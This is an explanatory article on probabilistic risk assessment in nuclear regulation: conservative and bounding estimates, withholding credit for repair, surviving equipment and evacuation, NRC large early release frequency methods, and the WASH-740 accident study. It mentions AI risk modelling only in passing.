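# Conservative bounds on severity in probabilistic risk assessment and their use for AI failures

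## Risk assessment, severity and what it means to give credit

Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) is a systematic analysis of what can go wrong in a hazardous activity, how likely it is and what the consequences would be. Engineers developed it largely for nuclear reactors, whose worst accidents are too rare to estimate their probability by counting them. PRA also has to estimate severity, the size of the harm if an accident happens, which depends heavily on what happens after the accident begins. For example, a crew may restart a failed pump, or people living nearby may leave in time. Analysts give *credit* to a safeguard, repair or response when they assume it will work with some probability. If they instead treat it as absent or failed, it is an *uncredited mitigation*, and the estimated risk goes up.

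The vocabulary in this section comes from probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) of reactors. Analysts often withhold credit on purpose because the resulting figure is hard to criticize as optimistic. It is harder to establish that the figure is a true upper limit. This problem now arises for artificial intelligence too, where there is little accident history to show how well repairs and responses work. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, point out that classical PRA assumes analysts can specify most failures in advance, which suits a reactor better than a language model working in open-ended settings.

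### Three questions and an event tree

Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, defined risk as a set of triplets, each consisting of a scenario in which something goes wrong, its likelihood and its consequence. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, has used this definition ever since, according to Siu, Stutzke and colleagues (2016), in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking*. Many analysts shorten it to probability times consequence. The product is useful for comparing a plant with a numerical goal, but it doesn't distinguish frequent small accidents from rare large ones. An accident that injures one person every ten years and an accident that injures a thousand people every ten thousand years both come to 0.1 injuries per year, though few people would manage them the same way.

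Analysts find the scenarios by drawing event trees. An event tree is a diagram that starts with an initiating event and splits at each safeguard into a success and a failure, so that each path through it is one possible scenario. The NRC's *Glossary of Risk-Related Terms in Support of Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (2013) gives the example of a skydiver, where the initiating event is the jump. If the main parachute opens, the jumper floats to the ground. If it doesn't, the tree splits again on whether the reserve parachute opens, and only the path where both fail ends in a casualty.

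Suppose the main parachute fails once in 1,000 jumps and the reserve fails once in 100 times a jumper needs it. The casualty then happens once in 100,000 jumps. If an analyst gives the reserve no credit, they set its probability of failure to 1, and the estimated casualty rate rises to once in 1,000 jumps. The 1 in 100 for the reserve would often come from a fault tree, a second diagram that traces a failure back to its causes, such as a broken rip cord or a dead battery in the automatic opener.

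Multiplying the two numbers is valid only if the second is how often the reserve fails when the main parachute has already failed. If the same careless packer folded both, the chance that both fail is higher than 1 in 100,000. Engineers call the failure of several safeguards from one shared cause a common-cause failure. One NRC example is bad fuel oil that stops two emergency diesel generators at once.

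### Core damage, release and harm to people

Jackson and colleagues recount that the first large application of event and fault trees was the Reactor Safety Study, which the NRC published in 1975. Until then, designers had concentrated on the rupture of a large cooling pipe as the accident a plant had to survive. The study showed that small pipe breaks could contribute more to risk, so the focus on the most dramatic accident had drawn attention away from more important ones.

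Reactor studies since then have had three levels. A Level 1 PRA stops at damage to the nuclear fuel, and its main result is the core damage frequency (CDF), the estimated number of accidents per reactor-year that seriously damage the fuel. A Level 2 PRA follows those accidents into the containment, the steel or concrete building around the reactor, and estimates how much radioactive material escapes and when. If the building stays leak-tight, even a badly damaged core may do little harm outside. A Level 3 PRA uses weather and population data to follow the release across the surrounding land and estimate deaths, illness and economic loss.

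Regulators frequently stop short of Level 3 and rely on stand-ins that are easier to compute. Siu and colleagues explain that the NRC uses CDF as a proxy for the risk of later cancer deaths. For the risk of prompt death near the plant, it uses the large early release frequency (LERF), the estimated frequency of large, unmitigated releases that occur before people nearby can take shelter or leave. When the NRC published its glossary, the Commission had approved no formal definition of "large", though its staff had considered several. Under one, a release is large if it would cause at least one prompt death. Under another, a release is large if it comes from an accident that combines severe core damage, a breached cooling system and early failure of the containment. This second definition depends only on what happened to the plant, so nobody has to calculate the amount released.

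Questions of credit come up at every level. At Level 1 they often concern recovery, which means restoring a failed function during the accident, by repair or other means. (The NRC uses "repair" for fixing the cause of the failure and "recovery" for getting the function back some other way, but the wider sense is common.) In a typical earthquake analysis, for instance, the analyst assumes that the plant loses outside power and removes the option of restoring it from the event trees. At Level 2 the question is more often equipment survivability, or whether equipment keeps working in the heat, pressure and radiation of a severe accident. Plants qualify their safety equipment for the accidents they were designed to withstand, and conditions in a severe accident are likely to be different. At Level 3 an analyst who credits an evacuation has to assume that somebody has planned and practised it.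 The rules for estimating LERF limit several of these credits.

"No credit" therefore always means no credit *from some point onward*. A Level 2 analyst who assumes that everything fails after core damage still uses a CDF that credits the emergency pumps, backup power and operators that usually prevent core damage.

### Conservative, bounding and best-estimate analysis

The NRC glossary distinguishes "conservative" from "worst-case", terms that people outside the field use almost interchangeably. A *conservative* analysis rests on assumptions meant to make the result "less favorable than the expected outcome", but it need not find the worst result. A *bounding* analysis is the extreme case of a conservative one, and its result must "meet or exceed the maximum severity of all credible outcomes", in frequency as well as in magnitude. For the probability that an operator makes a mistake, a conservative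 analyst enters a value that the true probability is unlikely to exceed, while a bounding analyst enters 1.0.

A conservative assumption is one that the analyst *expects* to push the estimate above the true risk. A bounding estimate is meant to be at least as high as the true value in every case it covers, so a single case that exceeds it refutes it. It covers only "credible" outcomes, so someone has to judge which outcomes are credible. An analysis that exaggerates the harm but understates how often it happens does not bound the risk. The glossary relaxes the requirement to bound both harm and frequency for screening, where the analyst wants only to show that an event matters too little to include in the model. Depending on the event, a low enough frequency or a mild enough outcome can be enough to justify leaving it out.

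A *best estimate* is meant to be realistic, with its uncertainty stated openly instead of hidden in pessimistic inputs. The NRC notes that PRA analysts generally reserve the term for physical calculations, such as the rise in pressure when hydrogen burns inside the containment. For their own results, such as core damage frequency (CDF), they report the mean of a probability distribution.

Real studies mix these approaches. Siu and colleagues describe the common practice of first running every scenario with conservative assumptions, then refining only the ones that look important. This saves much labour, but it leaves pessimism of unknown size in the scenarios that analysts didn't refine, and they warn against using such a model for a purpose it was not built for. NRC policy is that a PRA should be as realistic as practicable, though analysts have long disagreed about how much pessimism it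 should contain.

### Severity as a category and as a quantity

Withholding credit has quite different effects depending on whether the analyst measures severity as a quantity or as a category. The quantity might be the amount of material released or the number of people killed. An accident either falls into a category, such as "large early release", or does not.

In an invented plant, serious failures occur at a frequency of 1 in 10,000 per year, or 10⁻⁴. After a serious failure, repair, equipment that survives the accident, or a response from outside can each prevent the severe outcome on its own. These fail with probabilities 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5, respectively. If the failures are independent, all three fail together with probability 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.03, and the severe outcome has a frequency of 10⁻⁴ × 0.03 = 3 × 10⁻⁶ per year. If assessors give no credit for any of the three, they set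 each probability to 1 and the frequency stays at 10⁻⁴ per year, about 33 times higher.

| Credit given to | Probability that all credited measures fail | Severe outcomes per year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 1 | 1 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Outside response only | 0.5 | 5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Repair only | 0.3 | 3 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Surviving equipment only | 0.2 | 2 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Repair and surviving equipment | 0.06 | 6 × 10⁻⁶ |
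| All three | 0.03 | 3 × 10⁻⁶ |

The severe outcome is the same in every row. Out of every 100 serious failures, 97 would have ended better, but the no-credit analyst counts them as severe along with the 3 that are. When severity is a category, refusing credit moves more accidents into the worst category without making the worst outcome any worse. It also doesn't cap the harm within that category, since a label like "large" sets a minimum but no maximum.

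Severity can also be measured as a quantity. Suppose a serious failure at the same plant releases 1,000 units of a toxic gas, and a filter, when it works, catches 90% of it. An analyst who credits the filter reports a release of 100 units, and one who doesn't reports 1,000. Not crediting the filter makes the reported release ten times as large but doesn't change the estimated frequency of serious failures. If a regulator calls any release above 500 units "large", however, the accident now counts as a large release, so the estimated frequency of large releases rises too.

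Level 2 studies combine the two measures. Analysts sort accidents into release categories and, as the NRC describes it, characterise each category by a bounding source term, which is an amount and timing of release chosen to cover the accidents in that category. If analysts put an accident in a worse category because they gave no credit, they also assign it that category's larger release. Reporting only frequency times consequence hides this, because either kind of refusal to give credit increases the product.

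Risk managers in other fields would call the 10⁻⁴ the plant's *inherent risk*, the risk before counting the safeguards, and the 3 × 10⁻⁶ its *residual risk*, the risk after counting them. The lower figure is less reliable, because an earthquake that wrecks the equipment may also block the roads that repair crews and outside responders need. The true frequency would then be above 3 × 10⁻⁶.

### Chance, ignorance and the six levels of treatment

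The 0.3 for repair involves two kinds of uncertainty. Even if the number is right, nobody can say whether the crew will succeed in the next accident. This is *aleatory* uncertainty, which comes from chance and can't be removed by further study. The number may also be wrong, and the real figure might be 0.1 or 0.6. Evidence can reduce this second kind, called *epistemic* uncertainty, because it comes from ignorance. Siu and colleagues illustrate the difference with a pump that engineers test repeatedly. The number of failures in the tests depends on chance, while uncertainty about the pump's underlying failure rate is epistemic, and some of it remains after the tests. Siu and colleagues also note that where to draw the line between the two kinds is a modelling decision.

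Setting a failure probability to 1 removes both sorts of doubt from the calculation, which makes it especially attractive where knowledge is poor. But a reader can no longer tell how poor the knowledge was.

Ignorance also makes it harder to tell what a realistic number would be. Siu and colleagues consider a plant whose CDF has a 5 percent chance of being below 10⁻⁶ per reactor-year and a 5 percent chance of being above 10⁻⁴. They use a standard skewed distribution, the lognormal. The most likely value is then 1.4 × 10⁻⁶, and the median, with equal chances on either side, is 1.0 × 10⁻⁵. The mean, which the NRC uses when it compares a plant with its guidelines, is 2.7 × 10⁻⁵. It is nearly twenty times the most likely value because of the small chance of a very high CDF, not because anyone has added deliberate pessimism.

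*Uncertainties in risk analysis* (Paté-Cornell, 1996) sorts the ways of treating uncertainty into six levels of increasing sophistication, numbered 0 to 5. The right-hand column below applies each level to the invented plant.

| Level | Treatment | What an analyst would report |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Identify the hazard | A serious failure could end in the severe outcome |
| 1 | Worst case | It does end in the severe outcome |
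| 2 | Plausible upper bound | The severe outcome, if a joint failure of all three measures seems plausible; otherwise something milder |
| 3 | Best estimate | No severe outcome, since 97 serious failures in 100 end without one |
| 4 | PRA with a single risk curve | The severe outcome has a frequency of 3 × 10⁻⁶ per year |
| 5 | PRA with a family of risk curves | That frequency, with a range showing how far off 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5 might be |

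A risk curve shows, for each size of loss, the frequency of losses at least that large. Analysts can draw a family of curves to show their uncertainty about these frequencies, which a single curve would average over.

Worst-case analysis is Level 1, one step above noticing that a hazard exists. It needs no probabilities, and it is sometimes enough for a decision, because if the worst case is tolerable, there is little reason to work out how often it happens. Its weakness is that an analyst can nearly always add one more failure and get a worse outcome. Level 2 avoids this by considering only what seems plausible, much like the word "credible" in the NRC's definition of bounding. Level 3, the best estimate, can instead understate the danger. For the invented plant, the best estimate is that a serious failure ends tolerably, which doesn't help anyone plan for the three in a hundred serious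 failures that end worse.

A no-credit estimate inside a PRA combines Level 4 and Level 1. The 10⁻⁴ for serious failures is calculated from probabilities, as in Level 4. Repair, surviving equipment and outside response are then treated as in Level 1, by assuming that they do not help. The result is a frequency per year that looks like any other PRA result, but its severity component is assumed rather than estimated.

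## How large early release estimates leave out recovery, surviving equipment and mitigation

When the NRC began to use risk estimates in licensing decisions in the 1990s, most American reactors had no Level 3 study, so their operators could not easily calculate how a change to the plant would affect people living nearby. The agency adopted large early release frequency (LERF) as a substitute because most operators had already done enough Level 2 work to estimate it. A LERF estimate depends on how much the analyst relies on repairs, surviving equipment and evacuation in the hours after fuel damage. The NRC's simplified method gives all three little credit unless the operator can justify more.

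### From a limit on early deaths to a release frequency

The NRC's *Acceptability of Probabilistic Risk Assessment Results for Risk-Informed Activities* (2020) defines LERF as the frequency of rapid, unmitigated releases that occur before emergency measures outside the plant take effect. "Early" therefore means early relative to the evacuation. "Unmitigated" mostly means that the release has not passed through water, which traps much of the radioactive material in a process called *scrubbing*. LERF excludes late releases, which can also be large and may cause cancers years afterwards, so even a LERF estimate that was certainly too high would not bound the total harm from reactor accidents.

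Brookhaven National Laboratory worked out the link between LERF and early deaths in the NRC's *An Approach for Estimating the Frequencies of Various Containment Failure Modes* (2004). It started from the agency's safety goal that, for the average person within a mile of the site, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1 percent of the risk from all other accidents. Americans' risk from other accidents, such as car crashes, is about 5 × 10⁻⁴ per year, so the limit for reactor accidents is 5 × 10⁻⁷ per year.

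To turn this into a limit on LERF, the analysts needed the average share of people within a mile who would die in a large early release. An earlier study had divided the surroundings of a plant into 16 sectors, placed one person in each and simulated a release big enough to kill at least one of them. Averaged over the weather, the plume covered only about a third of one sector, which gives a share of roughly 1/16 × 1/3, or 0.02. If large early releases are the only ones that can kill people quickly, then:

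LERF × 0.02 ≤ 5 × 10⁻⁷ per year, so LERF ≤ 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ per year.

The analysts rounded this down to 10⁻⁵ to leave a margin for uncertainty. The guideline combines realism and caution, since the 0.02 is an average over weather conditions but the calculations used a site with less favourable weather than most.

The same study suggested counting a release as "large" once about 2.5 to 3 percent of the core's iodine or tellurium escapes within roughly four hours, which is enough to kill one person within a mile on average. Several utilities set the threshold higher, at 10 percent of the iodine and caesium, which lowers the LERF estimate for some plants by a factor of six or more.

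### Seven questions for a large dry containment

The NRC's simplified method is for plants that have a Level 1 PRA but no detailed Level 2 study. Brookhaven drew event trees for five types of plant. One is for pressurized-water reactors with a *large dry containment*, a building that relies on its volume and strength to withstand an accident. In these reactors, water under high pressure carries heat from the core to steam generators. Analysts using the method answer seven questions about each core damage accident.

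1. How often does the accident damage the core, and in what state does it leave the plant? The answer comes from the Level 1 PRA, along with whatever credits that study gave.

2. Is the containment sealed when the accident starts? A valve may have failed to close, a steam generator tube may have burst, or reactor water may have broken into a low-pressure pipe outside the building. If the leak exceeds 100 percent of the containment's volume per day, the analyst skips to question 7. Water covering the break may scrub the release enough to keep it from being large, but the analyst has to establish that.

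3. Has the reactor's cooling system lost its pressure by the time molten fuel reaches the bottom of the vessel? Larger pipe breaks relieve the pressure by themselves, while after small breaks and most other upsets it stays high. A plant may take credit for operators who open relief valves after core damage, or for a hot pipe that fails first and lets the pressure out, if it can justify doing so.

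4. Does restored cooling stop the damage before the fuel melts through the vessel? This is the main place for recovery. Analysts can reuse the Level 1 estimate of how quickly crews restore electric power and apply it to the time between core damage and vessel failure. After an earthquake or tornado, the NRC considers recovery in that time unlikely.

5. Do the steam generator tubes hold? Very hot gas from the core can weaken them until they burst, which may open a path around the containment. Recovery can make this worse. Water injected onto an overheated core turns to steam, which can raise the pressure and push hot gas towards the tubes.

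6. Does the containment survive when the vessel fails? The method assigns a probability of failure of 0.01 if the cooling system is at low pressure and 0.05 if it is at high pressure. The threats include steam explosions, burning hydrogen and fine particles of molten fuel that heat the air inside the building.

7. Is an early death possible? The analyst compares the time from the declaration of a general emergency to the release with the time needed to warn and evacuate the neighbours. After an earthquake or high wind, the default answer is that they do not get away in time. To claim otherwise, the plant has to provide evidence for that particular accident.

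The probabilities in question 6, called *split fractions*, are the only ones Brookhaven supplies in this tree. The NRC calls the trees "somewhat bounding" because each split fraction has to cover most plants of the type. A plant may use a lower figure if it can justify one. An extra event tree covers late containment failure after earthquakes and high winds, because people who can't leave may still be there when a late release begins. For reactors that are shut down, the method gives no credit for evacuation if the operators' wrong diagnosis caused the core damage, because they might also be slow to raise the alarm.

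The method leaves out any reduction in the release from the containment sprays after the containment has failed. These nozzles rain water inside the building to wash radioactive particles out of the air. They might well keep running after the building has failed, and some plant studies included their effect on the release. Because the method leaves it out, releases that the sprays would have kept below the 3 percent threshold still count as large.

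### One accident followed to a number

Suppose that a pressurized-water reactor loses the water supply to its steam generators, and that this damages the core at a frequency of 2 × 10⁻⁵ per reactor-year. The containment is sealed. The analyst gives no credit for operators lowering the pressure, for restored cooling or for evacuation. A separate calculation for the plant puts the chance that the tubes burst at 0.02. (All these inputs are invented, but the 0.05 and 0.01 below are the NRC's split fractions.)

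| Path to a large early release | Calculation | Frequency per reactor-year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Steam generator tubes burst | 2 × 10⁻⁵ × 0.02 | 4.0 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Tubes hold, containment fails | 2 × 10⁻⁵ × 0.98 × 0.05 | 9.8 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Total | | 1.4 × 10⁻⁶ |

Suppose the plant's analysts show that operators would lower the pressure in nine cases out of ten, and that the tubes always hold at low pressure. The high-pressure cases then contribute a tenth of the previous total, or 1.4 × 10⁻⁷. The low-pressure cases contribute 2 × 10⁻⁵ × 0.9 × 0.01, or 1.8 × 10⁻⁷. The total falls to 3.2 × 10⁻⁷, less than a quarter of the original estimate. If the analysts also credit a completed evacuation in half the remaining cases, the total falls to 1.6 × 10⁻⁷.

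The original estimate of 1.4 × 10⁻⁶ would be about fourteen times higher, at 2 × 10⁻⁵, if the containment were also assumed to always fail, because every core damage accident in this sequence would then become a large early release. The method gives little credit to people and equipment that have to act during the accident, but a great deal to the containment, a thick building that only has to stay intact.

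### The acceptance guidelines and the tenfold margin

Plants mostly need these numbers when they ask the NRC to approve a change, such as a longer interval between equipment tests. The NRC's *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2018) contains the guidelines for judging the result, per reactor-year:

| NRC response to the proposed change | Increase in CDF | Increase in LERF |
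| --- | --- | --- |
| Will consider it, usually without a calculation of the plant's total | Below 10⁻⁶ | Below 10⁻⁷ |
| Will consider it only if the plant's total is below 10⁻⁴ for CDF or 10⁻⁵ for LERF, whichever the change increases | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| Will not normally consider it | Above 10⁻⁵ | Above 10⁻⁶ |

A change has to satisfy both sets of guidelines. The agency treats the boundaries as approximate and expects more detailed analysis the closer a result is to a boundary. For results far below the boundary, it accepts a simple bounding analysis without a detailed study of uncertainty, although its general policy favors realistic analysis.

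For the simplified LERF method, the NRC takes "far below" the guideline to mean about a tenth of it or less. A plant with an estimate that low doesn't need a detailed Level 2 study. If the estimate is higher, further analysis may be necessary. With a guideline of 10⁻⁵ for total LERF, the cut-off is about 10⁻⁶. The invented accident above slightly exceeds this even before the analyst adds the plant's other accidents.

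A low estimate from the simplified method is enough to end the analysis, but a high one doesn't show that the plant is dangerous, because leaving out mitigations may account for much of it. Using a rough estimate this way is sensible, provided the method never underestimates by more than the margin.

### Where the simple method came out too high and too low

Brookhaven tested an early draft of the method on nine plants, using studies that the NRC had requested from plant operators in 1988. For each plant, the analysts applied the simplified event trees to the Level 1 results and compared the output with the plant's own Level 2 results. They counted the Level 2 results in three ways: all early failures and bypasses of the containment, only releases of at least 3 percent of the iodine, caesium or tellurium, and only releases of at least 10 percent of the iodine and caesium. Eight of the plants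 appear below, with frequencies per reactor-year from the NRC report. The first four are pressurized-water reactors and the other four are boiling-water reactors.

| Plant | CDF | All early failures and bypasses | Releases of at least 3% | Releases of at least 10% | Simplified method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Surry | 7.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ |
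| Davis-Besse | 6.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 7.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 6.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 6.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 7.4 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Palo Verde | 9.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Sequoyah | 1.7 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 8.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.2 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Peach Bottom | 5.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.6 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.7 × 10⁻⁸ | 4.2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Oyster Creek | 3.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 7.8 × 10⁻⁷ | 3.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 3.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.8 × 10⁻⁶ |
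| Limerick | 4.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 4.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.6 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.6 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Grand Gulf | 1.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 7.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 6.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 5.4 × 10⁻⁷ | 3.4 × 10⁻⁶ |

The simplified method gave nearly the same result as the plant's detailed study at Surry, where most large early releases bypass the containment. The method assumes that every core damage accident with a bypass produces a large early release.

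The simplified estimate was much too high for Peach Bottom. It was about three times the plant's own figure for all early failures, because the draft used high probabilities of containment failure. It was 16 times the plant's figure for releases of at least 3 percent, and more than 150 times for those of at least 10 percent. Boiling-water reactors have a *suppression pool*, a large body of water that condenses steam and scrubs radioactive material on its way out. The draft included a question about the pool, but Brookhaven concluded that it still didn't fully account for the pool's effect. The results for Limerick followed the same pattern.

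The gap between the simplified method's estimate and a plant's own can be wider for accidents that start with an earthquake. For earthquakes at Oyster Creek, the plant's study gave a LERF of 7.1 × 10⁻⁸ and the simplified method gave 3.3 × 10⁻⁶, nearly the whole seismic CDF of 3.6 × 10⁻⁶. The method assigned a probability of 1 to containment failure in the most important of these accidents. At McGuire, the ninth plant, earthquakes and tornadoes were much rarer than ordinary power cuts but still contributed significantly to core damage, because nobody could expect to restore outside power afterwards. Brookhaven recommended setting the probability of restoring emergency cooling to zero after earthquakes, tornadoes and fires.

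The estimates that were too low are more worrying for anyone who wants a bound. At Davis-Besse the shortfall was tiny, and it disappears if only releases of at least 3 percent count. It arose because the simplified tree had no branch for molten fuel touching the containment's side wall and breaching it. The plant's analysts gave this a probability of 0.2 in some accidents.

The disagreement at Palo Verde was over evacuation. In some accidents, the containment loses its cooling and fails many hours later, and that failure then disables core cooling. The draft method assumed that nearby residents would have left by then. The plant's study assumed that some might not have, and Brookhaven later recommended counting such accidents towards LERF unless the operator could demonstrate an effective evacuation.

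The simplified tree for Grand Gulf left out a mitigation that could make a release worse. Under the plant's emergency procedures, operators would flood the space around the reactor vessel after it had failed, and vent the vessel by opening valves in the main steam lines. This gave radioactive material a way out, and it dominated the plant's own estimate of LERF. The simplified tree's estimate was less than half the plant's figure for all early failures. Leaving out a mitigation is pessimistic only if the mitigation does no harm of its own. Brookhaven's later trees for boiling-water reactors include a question about venting.

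The tenfold margin would have covered all these shortfalls, since the worst was a factor of about two. But none of the eight simplified estimates is below 10⁻⁶, so a strict reading of the rule would have required more analysis of every plant. That includes Peach Bottom, Oyster Creek and Limerick, whose own figures for releases of at least 3 percent were already well below the cut-off.

Still, the test compared one model with another, and the detailed studies could be wrong too. Their frequencies for releases of at least 3 percent range from 1.6 × 10⁻⁷ at Limerick to 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ at Palo Verde, a factor of almost ninety. Siu and colleagues later compared LERF estimates from this generation of studies with newer ones from operators' licence amendment requests. They also looked at accident statistics, because critics had complained after the 2011 Fukushima meltdowns that PRAs give major accidents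 a far lower frequency than the worldwide record implies. George Apostolakis, then an NRC commissioner, suspected that the critics' analysis was oversimplified. But if a plant's CDF estimate is too low, giving no credit for recovery, surviving equipment or mitigation after core damage may not raise the LERF estimate enough to compensate.

### How a plant earns credit

If a plant's simplified estimate is too high, analysts can try to show that some of the mitigations would work. The rules for this come from a joint standard of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) and the American Nuclear Society (ANS), which the NRC endorses with exceptions and clarifications. The standard covers a full Level 1 PRA but only the part of Level 2 needed to estimate LERF.

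The standard defines three *capability categories* for many tasks, each requiring more detail, realism and plant-specific information than the last. The NRC expects Category II, which represents current good practice, to be enough for most applications, though a lower category can suffice for some requirements. A plant with plenty of margin can therefore keep some conservative defaults instead of producing the evidence needed to take credit for recovery, surviving equipment or mitigation.

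Analysts must identify actual repair experience before they credit a repair, according to a list of the NRC staff's positions on the standard kept by Sandia National Laboratories. The staff objected that the original wording might let a plant use industry data instead of its own record. They also acknowledged that a single plant is unlikely to have repaired enough pumps to support an estimate, so analysts need broader experience in addition to the plant's own. But past repairs are weaker evidence for a severe accident than for an ordinary breakdown, because the crew may be unable to reach the pump.

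The standard also requires analysts to consider whether equipment can work in degraded conditions. The staff added the example that venting or failure of the containment *before* core damage can create a harsh environment for equipment meant to prevent that damage. This is one reason early and late safeguards in an event tree may not fail independently.

The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Assessment of Equipment Capability to Perform Reliably under Severe Accident Conditions* (2017) covers electrical equipment and instruments that have to work after core damage. Heat, pressure, radiation, flooding and explosive gas can degrade or destroy them, and may also keep workers from replacing them. The agency recommends moving, separating or shielding the equipment. Where that isn't feasible, engineers should estimate the conditions it would face and how long it would have to work, then use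 tests or analysis to assess whether it would. Giving the equipment no credit takes much less work, which probably explains some of the appeal of doing so.

Credit for scrubbing also requires evidence. In the NRC's simplified method, a burst steam generator tube counts as an open path to the outside unless the analyst can show that the generator contains enough water to catch the radioactive material. When a reactor is shut down behind a temporary hatch, the plant needs technical support, such as a computer simulation of the accident, to take credit for the hatch delaying and reducing the release.

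### The inspection procedure of April 2026

NRC inspectors use many of the same defaults when they judge how serious a plant's mistake was. The NRC's *Containment Integrity Significance Determination Process* (2026) gives them a "reasonably conservative, order-of-magnitude" way to estimate how much a mistake raised LERF. An increase of less than 10⁻⁷ per reactor-year is rated green, the least serious colour. An increase from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ is white, from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ is yellow, and 10⁻⁵ or more is red. The thresholds for CDF are ten times higher, and the more serious of the two colours becomes the preliminary result.

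For mistakes that make core damage more likely, inspectors take each affected accident and multiply the increase in its frequency by a *LERF factor*, the assumed chance that core damage leads to a large early release. They don't give extra credit for operators who lower the pressure or flood the area under the vessel after core damage, unless the Level 1 model already includes the action. A few of the factors are:

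| Plant | Accident | LERF factor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Any | Reactor water escapes through a low-pressure system outside containment | 1.0 |
| Pressurized-water | Burst steam generator tube starts the accident | 1.0 |
| Pressurized-water, ice condenser containment | Loss of all AC power | 1.0 |
| Boiling-water, Mark I containment | Molten fuel falls onto a dry floor | 1.0 |
| Boiling-water, Mark I containment | High pressure, flooded floor | 0.6 |
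| Boiling-water, Mark II containment | High pressure | 0.3 |

The first two factors are 1.0 because the procedure assumes that the release reaches the outside without passing through water. Suppose a badly maintained valve raises the frequency of core damage by 3 × 10⁻⁷ per year, all of it from accidents in which reactor water escapes outside the containment. The mistake is green when measured by CDF, but with a LERF factor of 1.0, LERF also rises by 3 × 10⁻⁷, which is white. An NRC risk analyst can then evaluate the mistake in more detail. If the evaluation showed that water would cover the break and scrub the release sufficiently in three cases out of four, the increase in LERF would fall to 7.5 × 10⁻⁸ and the mistake would be green.

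For most other accidents at plants with large dry containments, inspectors skip the LERF calculation. Even with the 2004 method's split fraction of 0.05, the calculation wouldn't change the result. The LERF thresholds are ten times stricter than the CDF thresholds, so an accident with a factor below 0.1 can't get a worse colour from LERF than from CDF. The NRC makes an exception for plants built by Combustion Engineering, because the layout of their steam generators makes tubes much more likely to burst from the heat of the accident. The resulting bypasses contribute about ten times as much as at Westinghouse plants.

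Some of the procedure's assumptions aren't pessimistic. It assumes that accidents in which the containment slowly loses its cooling leave enough time for evacuation, so they generally don't count towards LERF. This assumption made the simplified method's estimate too low at Palo Verde. The procedure also gives partial credit for suppression pools at one type of boiling-water reactor. The NRC assumes that they cut a release by a factor of ten, so it allows a leak ten times larger before treating it as significant. An evacuation counts as effective once the authorities have made all reasonable efforts and people have had time to leave, even if some people remain. But if nobody lives within a mile of the plant, the analyst must assume that one person does.

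Some mistakes weaken the containment without affecting the chance of core damage. For these, inspectors assume a standard CDF for each type of reactor. A leak of more than 100 percent of the containment's volume per day, lasting over 30 days, is rated red at an ordinary pressurized-water reactor with a large dry containment, where the assumed CDF is 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year. The same leak is rated only white at an AP1000, a newer Westinghouse design with an assumed CDF of 10⁻⁶. Inspectors give the leaking containment the same credit in both cases, and the colours differ because the NRC assumes core damage is a hundred times less likely at the AP1000.

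## Worst-case release calculations that ignore safeguards

Some analysts calculate how much material would escape, or how much harm it would do, if the safeguards failed. The result is a quantity, such as a radiation dose or a number of deaths, often given without a frequency such as LERF. An early example was a 1957 study of reactor accidents, which Congress wanted for a debate about insurance. Regulators now use such calculations mainly to decide which safeguards a plant must have.

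### WASH-740, a damage estimate for a new technology

In the mid-1950s American companies were planning nuclear power stations, but nobody knew what an accident would cost. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC, 1957) reported to Congress that insurers offered up to $60 million of liability cover per installation. The AEC, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, wanted the government to cover all damage above that amount. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw the AEC for Congress, preferred to limit the government's share to $500 million.

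The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *The Structure of Atomic Regulation*, a history of the period, shows how quickly the damage estimates grew. In May 1956 AEC commissioner Willard Libby described a "worst possible case" in which all the radioactive material in a fairly small reactor escaped. He put the property damage at $50 million to $200 million. Senator Clinton Anderson asked why a limit of $500 million wouldn't be enough, and Libby answered that he wasn't sure his figures were upper limits. In June the AEC sent the committee new figures for larger plants, with a range that went up to $900 million for a plant with an electrical output of 200 megawatts.

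Brookhaven National Laboratory finished a fuller study in March 1957, the Atomic Energy Commission's *Theoretical Possibilities and Consequences of Major Accidents in Large Nuclear Power Plants*, usually known as WASH-740. It described a hypothetical reactor with an electrical output of 100 to 200 megawatts, about thirty miles from a major city. The reactor was assumed to have run for 180 days, long enough to build up nearly its full stock of fission products, the radioactive atoms that remain when uranium splits. It had a containment building, and the study's three cases differed in how much radioactive material escaped from it.

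| What escapes from the containment | Deaths | Injuries |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing, although all the fission products have left the core | None likely in the best conditions | None likely in the best conditions |
| All the noble gases and iodine, and 1% of the strontium | 2 to 900 | 10 to 13,000 |
| Half of all the fission products | 0 to 3,400 | 0 to 43,000 |

The ranges reflect different weather conditions and particle sizes. In the worst case, property damage ran from $500,000 to about $7 billion. The top figure was almost eight times the AEC's highest estimate from the year before, even though Brookhaven assumed that only half the fission products escaped, rather than all of them.

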